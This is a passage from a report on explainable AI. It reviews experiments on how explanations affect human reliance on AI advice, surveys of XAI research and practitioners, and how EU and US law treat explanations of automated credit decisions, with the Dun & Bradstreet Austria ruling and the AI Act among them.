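A simulatability test forces people to study the explanation, but they might not do so at work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same material in a simulatability test and in a decision task where participants could ignore the explanation. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

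In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement. In the other, 102 people made their own judgements about the meals, and 65 of them received the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who trusted this AI more when predicting its judgement | 58% | 42% |
| Participants who trusted this AI more when deciding for themselves | 35% | 65% |
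| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Performance on the prediction task did not show which explanation helped people more in the real task. People predicted the AI's decisions with 64% accuracy with either explanation, but in the real task they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Trust was also misleading, because most people who made the decisions themselves placed more trust in the explanations that led them to miss more errors.

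Explanations did help overall in this experiment. People judged 46% of the meals correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have done as well by always agreeing with it.

A small change in procedure may affect the result. Another 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them.

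### Person and AI together

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, almost anything that persuades them to follow it will look useful. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations, including one on loan defaults. In one of them, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

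Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews, or answer questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the most influential words. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the admission test, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the example of the loan officer. This did not happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes there.

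Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

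Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The combination outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and interpreted them more hopefully. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than whichever of the two was better alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse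 (g = −0.31).

The positive figure is based on 24 results and is compatible with no gain. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the figure. Lenders would also struggle to give their officers this feedback, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Empty explanations

Researchers often compare a new kind of explanation with no explanation. If people are satisfied with anything that looks like an explanation, this comparison cannot show that the content matters. A stricter comparison uses a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information. For example, a lender's letter might state that the application did not meet the lending criteria. An actionable explanation, by contrast, gives people something they can use in later cases.

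Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebic and actionable explanations in chess puzzles. Each puzzle required a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, or a pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. Participants did up to ten practice puzzles, and a program recommended the right move after each mistake. One group got only the move, a second also got placebic text, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got the move with actionable text, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help. The score was 1/√(moves × seconds), so fast solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

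Their next study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), split 189 participants into three equal groups. Participants chose the age at which fictional people should claim US Social Security benefits to receive the most over their lifetimes. In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best age after answering. One group also saw placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. Another saw actionable explanations, such as that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. Participants then answered ten test scenarios without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

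| Explanations in practice | Chess score, practice | Chess score, test | Error in filing age, practice | Error in filing age, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

In both tests, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group that received no explanation was not significant in chess, where only 70 people remained after the researchers removed unfinished and careless attempts. In the Social Security test, that advantage was significant for the bonuses (p = 0.036) but not for the errors (p = 0.07).

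Shymanski and colleagues expected any explanation, even an empty one, to raise satisfaction. In the chess study's survey, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session or the program, although the abstract presents the expectation as confirmed. With 96 respondents, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. The screen also blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed the people who received one.

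In the Social Security study, placebic explanations again did not raise satisfaction with the practice session. The researchers also used an equivalence test to check whether the placebic and actionable groups were practically the same in their satisfaction with the program. The two groups' satisfaction was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, although one group had learned more than the other. The group without explanations did not answer the question about the program.

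Neither study therefore shows that an explanation raises satisfaction regardless of its content, and the other evidence is mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues, in which placebic (empty) explanations raised trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones. They also cite work by Liu, who found that placebic explanations raised trust only when they seemed to come from a person. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a satisfaction survey can fail to distinguish an empty explanation from a useful one.

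### Explanations from language models

Language models can produce a fluent justification for any recommendation, and people tend to agree more often when they see one. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. They still agreed with it 77.3% of the time without any reasoning shown, and 81.3% of the time when it displayed brief reasoning. Much longer reasoning made almost no further difference (81.7%), so whether the AI showed reasoning seems to have mattered more than how detailed the reasoning was.

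AI advice can mislead professionals too, even when it comes with explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also reports that Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians agreed more with diagnoses when a language model's explanations accompanied them, although those explanations contained nontrivial errors.

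In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an assistant's answers, which cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own. Citations are offered as evidence for an answer and don't explain how the model reached it, but readers can use them, as they use explanations, to decide whether to believe the model.

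Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues then looked separately at cases where the physician and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right.

| | No citation seemed to support the assistant | At least one citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
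| Assistant wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Looking at the citations was reasonable, because the assistant was right on 93% of questions when most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% when they did not. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, physicians who had answered correctly usually changed their answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians' judgements determined which column a case fell into, so the comparison does not prove that the citations caused the change. Everyone saw citations, so the trial also cannot show how much of the overall gain came from them.

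The assistant alone might have done even better. The reported rates imply that it correctly answered 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions that three physicians rated.

### Reducing overreliance

Overreliance is also called automation bias, and a draft European standard includes a test for it. One way to reduce it is cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which this produced the most accurate decisions of all the arrangements tested. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing takes more effort. It is also not enough by itself, since the dermatologists answered first too and still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong one.

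Another approach is to give people reasons to doubt the AI's answer. In Bansal and colleagues' study, one version of the AI explained the two most likely answers, instead of only the most likely one, when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI improves accuracy only if people can find the right answer themselves. A more radical proposal, "evaluative AI", makes no recommendation and gives evidence for and against each option.

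In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or call for more research. They could check the evidence directly by opening the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw a language model's explanation of the verdict, and others saw its explanation of why it was more or less certain.

Participants most often named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they had a written explanation. A fluent summary may therefore discourage the checking that would expose its mistakes. This supports showing the loan officer the applicant's repayment records next to the recommendation, so that she does not have to rely on a paragraph about them.

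Links to sources are a weaker version of the same idea. Warren and colleagues describe a study in which links reduced overreliance even though participants clicked them only 22–28% of the time. The researchers in that study had selected reliable sources, so the sources' reputation may explain most of the reduction. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer.

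### Participants, stakes and faithfulness

Most participants in these trials were online workers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task. The dermatologists knew their field, but they answered exam questions and did not treat patients. The stakes were usually small. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, a wrong judgement cost participants $0.25 of their bonus. The trials also mostly tested people making decisions with an AI's help, so they offer little evidence about refused applicants, who have to work out from a letter what to change or whether to complain.

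The results also depend on the task, since they differed between beer reviews and book reviews. An explanation that helped people judge meals may therefore not help them judge loans.

These trials do not test faithfulness, and in several of them some or all of the explanations did not come from a model. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, Shymanski and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, and Bansal and colleagues wrote some of theirs. This is a sensible way to study how people react to explanations, but it does not show whether an actual explanation method would produce text that is both useful and true.

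People can badly misjudge how faithfully an explanation describes a model. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, participants saw different explanations of the same biased model and trusted it almost ten times as much when the explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias.

### Reusable experiment designs

Results would be easier to compare if researchers used the same tasks and measures. In spring 2025, specialists in AI and in human-computer interaction met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to draft experiments that others could reuse. Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe the outcome in *Explainability in Focus*. The group recommends checking an explanation's faithfulness and stability before testing it on people. It also distinguishes what people believe they understand from what they actually understand, and stated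 trust from observed reliance.

The choice of measures depends on the purpose. For an audit, the group considers joint accuracy and reliance irrelevant, and prioritizes the auditor's actual understanding and the explanation's faithfulness, stability and coverage of different cases. For decision support, joint accuracy and appropriate reliance come first.

In one of the researchers' three worked examples, medical experts correct a model that classifies tumour images. They see 20 images, of which the model gets about 3 wrong, and a comparison group works without explanations. To test directly whether explanations help people repair a model, the researchers then retrain it on the corrections and measure whether it has improved.

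The second example concerns how fair a hiring system seems to applicants, managers and watchdogs. It relies mainly on questionnaires, with online participants playing the applicants. It also includes measures of actual understanding and faithfulness, which are necessary because people's impressions of fairness could be as misleading as their trust.

The most complete design is for intensive care. Nurses choose which of ten patients should get a free bed, then see an AI's ranking and choose again. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees counterfactual explanations, and a third also sees feature attributions that compare patients. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong recommendations. In an optional final task, the nurses predict the AI's ranking for new patients, so the experiment can measure both understanding and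 usefulness in the same people.

A lender could adapt this design by replacing the nurses with loan officers and the patients with past applicants whose repayment records it knows. It would still have to choose the number of decisions and how large an improvement an explanation must produce to pass, because the group specifies neither. The group also leaves open whether participants in the tumour study should be told the AI's true accuracy or a set figure such as 95%, and an inflated figure could itself cause overreliance.

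## Surveys of researchers, practitioners and the literature

Researchers who develop explanation methods rarely test them with people, although estimates of how rarely differ widely. The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these contained a phrase that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read the 253 papers and found that 128 reported such a test, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

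The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and its list of phrases left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a test with people. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of about 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

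The tests that researchers did run were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. In many papers, researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. Such tests measure satisfaction, and an empty explanation can satisfy people as much as a useful one.

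*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found a similar pattern in research on recommendation systems. It distinguishes correctness, meaning that a system matches its designers' specifications, from effectiveness, meaning that it works as intended in the real world. Researchers tested correctness far more often than effectiveness. Of the papers, 88% used case studies and 63% compared systems, but only 19% used surveys and 4% used operational evaluations (figures reported in Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*).

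Correctness in this sense differs from faithfulness, because a system can match its specifications and still give the wrong reason for a decision. CSET cautions that its findings may not apply to other kinds of AI. It advises policymakers to invest in evaluation standards and in people who can judge evaluations, because a policy that requires explainability may fail if researchers measure explainability in different ways.

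### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from recent editions of three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select papers mainly about explaining models. They had the same model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. As a check, they repeated the procedure on 79 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 108 from ACL, a language-processing conference.

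| Claim | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New explanation method as the main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Tests of faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| New evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| User study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% | 0% | 4% |

About a fifth of the papers from the three main conferences were primarily theoretical. But Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the theory mostly dealt with side issues, which helps explain why formal definitions were so rare.

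The language model recorded what papers claimed, not whether the claims were sound. A paper that reported a single deletion test with a convenient replacement colour would count towards the 56%. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers at random, little more than one per question, and agreed with 88% of them. If the model were wrong about 12% of the papers on every question, the true share with user studies could be anywhere from zero to 23%, while the share proposing new methods would still be at least 65%. The finding that more papers propose new methods than include user studies is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

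The 56% may understate how often researchers test post-hoc methods, because only a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations. Half were mainly about models designed to be readable. Testing faithfulness is less of a problem for these models, because the decision rule is itself the explanation.

The 11% figure for user studies calls for similar caution. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods meant to help people do something, and exempt research that aims only to understand how networks work. Their survey counts both kinds of research, although a user study would add little to a paper on how a small network adds numbers. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

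### What users of explanation methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project. They received 43 replies and excluded nine from people who had used only readable models. Most of the remaining 34 respondents were researchers, 24 at universities and 6 in industry. Only three had used explanations to comply with regulations, so the survey provides little evidence about how lenders or hospitals meet their legal duties.

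Feature attribution was the most common approach. Twenty-four people had used it, and together they named 16 techniques. When asked why they had chosen a particular method, 52.9% of respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited its popularity and 29.4% cited rigorous research backing. Respondents could give several reasons, so someone who chose a method for convenience may also have considered the research.

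They also reported how they had checked whether the explanations were correct, again with several answers allowed.

| Check | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Did sanity checks relevant to the subject | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| None, but the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% |
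| None, and they were unsure whether the explanations were correct | 8.8% |

The most common check measures whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. People who relied on their own expectations, without consulting an expert, also risked accepting a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. About a quarter did not know how to set a method's parameters, and almost as many did not know which method to choose. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem when explanations conflicted.

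Most respondents still found the methods useful, with 44.1% saying they had helped significantly and another 32.4% moderately. This is compatible with the lack of checks, because an explanation can give a developer a useful idea that she then tests in another way. If an attribution suggests that a model relies on a faulty column of data, she can correct the column and see whether the model improves. An applicant who receives a letter explaining a decision usually has no way to run such a test.

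The sample was small and people chose whether to take part. Even a random sample of 34 would give the 44% figure a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

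The answers do not fully support their conclusion that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for practical work. The questionnaire did not ask why people had not used a metric, and some may have lacked the time or suitable software.

### Many metrics and overlapping names

Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, including new versions of existing ones. They started from existing reviews, followed the references, and read 866 papers in full. They kept 362, each of which introduced at least one metric or a new version of one. They matched each of their 41 groups of metrics to one or more of seven properties that a good explanation should have. Other researchers use different names for many of these properties.

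| Property | Meaning | Related names in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is short | Compactness, simplicity, complexity |
| Plausibility | It matches what people expect | Coherence, localization |
| Coverage | Every decision can have one | Broadness, representativeness |
| Fidelity | It reflects the model's real reasoning | Faithfulness, correctness |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | Stability, robustness |
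| Consistency | The same case gets the same explanation every time | Stability |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and works on many models | Scalability, portability |

A lender that advertises "stable" explanations could mean either continuity or consistency. A method with no random steps automatically passes a consistency test but may fail a continuity test. "Consistency" is also ambiguous, because some researchers use it to mean agreement between the explanations of different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude this meaning from their definition because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons.

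A terminology standard could settle these names without new research, but not how to measure faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity. Eighteen of the 41 groups measure it directly and three more do so in part, but the review found no universally accepted approach.

The review excluded papers that only reused an existing metric, so the number of papers in each group reflects how often researchers proposed new versions. The metrics in the largest group, with 119 papers, compare explanations with data for which the right answer is supposedly known. Another 75 papers proposed tests that use the explanation to decide how to alter the input, such as the deletion test. Eight groups have only one paper each.

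The largest group also mixes two kinds of tests. In some, researchers plant the real reason in artificial data. In others, people mark what they consider important, and researchers treat those marks as the right answer. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the second kind tends to measure plausibility.

Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing explanations with random ones, which sets a minimum but does not show how much better than random is good enough. They also warn against judging a method by a score it was designed to optimise. For example, a counterfactual search is designed to find a small change, so finding one is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

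Explanations in ordinary prose had the least support, with published uses for only two of the 41 groups. The database search ended in January 2025, so the review may omit more recent tests of language models' written reasoning. It also left out experiments with people and did not run any of the metrics.

### Why researchers have not agreed

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers invented methods before deciding what an explanation was for, so later results could not build on earlier ones. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) regard an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, and complain that researchers rarely discuss which human question it answers. One example is the refused applicant's share of 0.055 for credit history, which is correct but easy to misread. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*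 (2026) adds that researchers pursue incompatible goals under the same label.

One view is that the field is young and that agreement will follow from practice. Deep learning developed this way, with successful methods appearing long before a theory of why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was easy to see because predictions became more accurate. Explanation research has no such measure, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

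Their reply is convincing for feature attribution, where a method can rank near the top on one faithfulness metric and near the bottom on another. It is less convincing for tasks that researchers have set with a known answer. In the public competition on finding a network's intermediate steps, later entrants clearly beat earlier scores, although researchers had not agreed on what an explanation is.

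In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) calls some of the problems "growing pains of a nascent field". He hopes for a counterpart to ImageNet, the image classification challenge that became the agreed measure of progress in computer vision. Vision researchers could agree on that challenge without first agreeing on a definition of vision, so explainability researchers may find it easier to agree on a task than on a definition of explanation.

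*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a mathematical definition of interpretability, although it cites Murphy's claim that no universal one will ever exist. Under this definition, a model is interpretable if it and its user reach the same results from the same inputs, which is close to simulatability. Checking this directly is computationally infeasible, so the paper adds assumptions to make it manageable. Even a precise definition may therefore not provide a usable test. This one also covers only whether a person can follow a model and does not address whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful.

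Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the objection that existing methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard them and try new ones. They answer that foundations need not be theorems about today's methods. Clear goals and tests would also help researchers judge their replacements.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the argument that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner, while theory may take years. They respond that sound principles could bring larger gains and prevent wasted effort. This is a prediction, and their own survey partly supports the opposing argument, since most respondents had benefited from the methods without those principles. They want researchers to prioritize definitions and evaluation, and offer a checklist for doing so, but they do not ask them to stop developing methods.

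Researchers who study the inside of neural networks are having a similar argument. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines. In response to the objection that practical success is proof enough, it argues that anyone who claims a method steers a model well still has to define "well" and check whether success on a benchmark carries over to real use. It also lists the objections that the field is too young or moves too fast for standards, and that standards could stifle creativity.

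The surveys cannot show which account of the cause is right, because a shortage of definitions could be a cause of the disagreement or just a sign of a young field. They offer a little evidence on whether practice is already producing agreement. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the share of papers with a formal definition stayed at 7% from one NeurIPS to the next, and fell from 16% to 10% at ICML and from 14% to 11% at ICLR. User studies did not become noticeably more common at any of the three conferences. The comparison covers only one year, and the falls may be due to chance, but Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for more rigorous evaluation as early as 2017.

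## What courts and regulators have accepted as an explanation

When someone complains about the reasons a company gave for turning them down, a court or regulator has to rule on whether those reasons were good enough, even though researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations. European law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and US law requires lenders to name their main reasons for refusing credit.

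### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, that rated her as not creditworthy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the agency had to explain to her.

CK had first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for decisions made solely by automated means. The agency challenged the order in court. It had already sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it argued that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret.

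In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from this information how the agency had arrived at her score. Even from a true statement about equal weights, she could not have learned what could change the result, just as the loan applicant could not learn this from the equal shares for debt and credit history.

The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court had to work out what the agency should disclose. The court also saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. It showed that CK had very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

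The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

With the full list of points for each factor (say, 20 points for anyone aged 30 to 39), CK could apply the formula to her own data and compare the result with her score. A match would not prove that the agency had used this formula, so the expert also asked for a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A formula invented for CK alone would probably not fit the other cases.

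### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her tell which of her data the agency used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the agency used them. The GDPR entitles people to contest a decision, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Having a complicated system does not exempt a company from this duty to explain.

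The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The ruling does not forbid a company from disclosing its formula.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept information on how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the refused loan applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been low. But the Court did not specify how many such changes a company must report, or whether people must be able to make them.

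Knowing what would have changed a decision can be useful even if nobody can make that change. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) discusses a 55-year-old applicant whom a bank would have approved if she were 50 or younger. She cannot become younger, but she could use this information in court to argue that the model discriminates by age.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If a company believes that the information is a trade secret or would reveal other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

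### Whether anyone can check the explanation

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal requirement. An explanation that described a procedure the agency had not used would be inadequate, however convincing it was. The Court also addressed the contradiction in CK's case. If the result the agency gave her does differ from the assessment behind the refusal, the agency has to explain the difference and how it arrived at that assessment.

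The Court of Justice said much less about how anyone could verify an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the agency had based its decision on the reasons it gave. It warned that any company could otherwise give false information, which would make the right useless. The Court of Justice answered this question together with two others, and its answer does not include a right to verify the explanation. It noted that people can check their personal data under another part of the same article. CK could therefore discover an error in her data, such as a wrong date of birth, but not whether the agency had misdescribed how it used the data.

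The information on how different data would have changed the result is easier to test. An applicant told by letter that low debt would have got her the loan can pay down the debt and apply again, although the lender may have retrained its model by then. Applicants can't run this test on data they can't change, such as CK's date of birth.

A court or data protection authority is in a better position to test an explanation, because it can see material the company considers secret. The GDPR also lets authorities demand all the information they need for their work. An authority could recalculate CK's score, or change one input at a time and see whether the result changed as the agency had described. However, the ruling requires companies to hand over secrets so that the authority can decide how much to disclose. It does not require the authority to test the explanation, and it sets no minimum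 accuracy for explanations.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and systems that are part of products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, understand its output, stay alert to overreliance and override it where necessary. Górski points out that these provisions mainly concern what the system's provider must give the deployer. They could help a loan officer, but they do not entitle the applicant to anything.

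Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that the deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer used a model but made the final decision.

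The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of them, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

| Provision | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III | The deployer and its staff | 2 December 2027 |
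| Articles 13 and 14, for systems in regulated products | The deployer and its staff | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, for most uses listed in Annex III | The person affected by the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The amending regulation did not change the wording of Article 86 or the date it takes effect. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, notes that the postponement applies to only one chapter of the Act and not to other obligations for high-risk systems. Formally, people have therefore had the right to an explanation since August.

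It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. Another transitional rule exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a lender avoid Article 86 for years by keeping an old model. Public authorities must bring systems intended for their use into compliance by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation does not resolve how these rules fit together.

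Even once Article 86 takes full effect, it may add little for many people, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 remains secondary to the GDPR. Górski argues that the article does not apply to credit scoring, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

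These laws do not specify what a meaningful explanation must contain. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) says it must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Górski argues that a technical explanation is not enough, and that lenders should also justify the decision by legal and social norms. This would help an applicant who cannot tell from a list of weights whether the lender treated her lawfully. But a lender could give a sound justification that had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. High debt may be a good reason to refuse someone, even if the model's output was based on her neighbourhood. A justification therefore cannot replace a faithful explanation, and Górski asks for both.

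### Credit refusal letters in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to state the specific principal reasons. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), quotes the requirement that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This too requires explanations to be faithful, so the hypothetical lender that gave low income as its reason for a refusal based on debt and credit history would break the rule.

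Regulation B includes sample letters that lenders may adapt. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, one sample form lists 23 reasons and leaves one space for any other reason. The lender in the earlier example could tick "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "limited credit experience". The form encourages lenders to explain every refusal in a few familiar phrases, whether or not those phrases describe how the model produced the decision.

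Credit scoring systems produce such phrases by attaching a code to each factor and ranking the codes. On a scorecard, every factor earns the applicant some points, so the lender can calculate where she lost the most. It still has to decide what to compare her with. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and also a comparison with all applicants. These invented figures show that the choice can change the order of the reasons:

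| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
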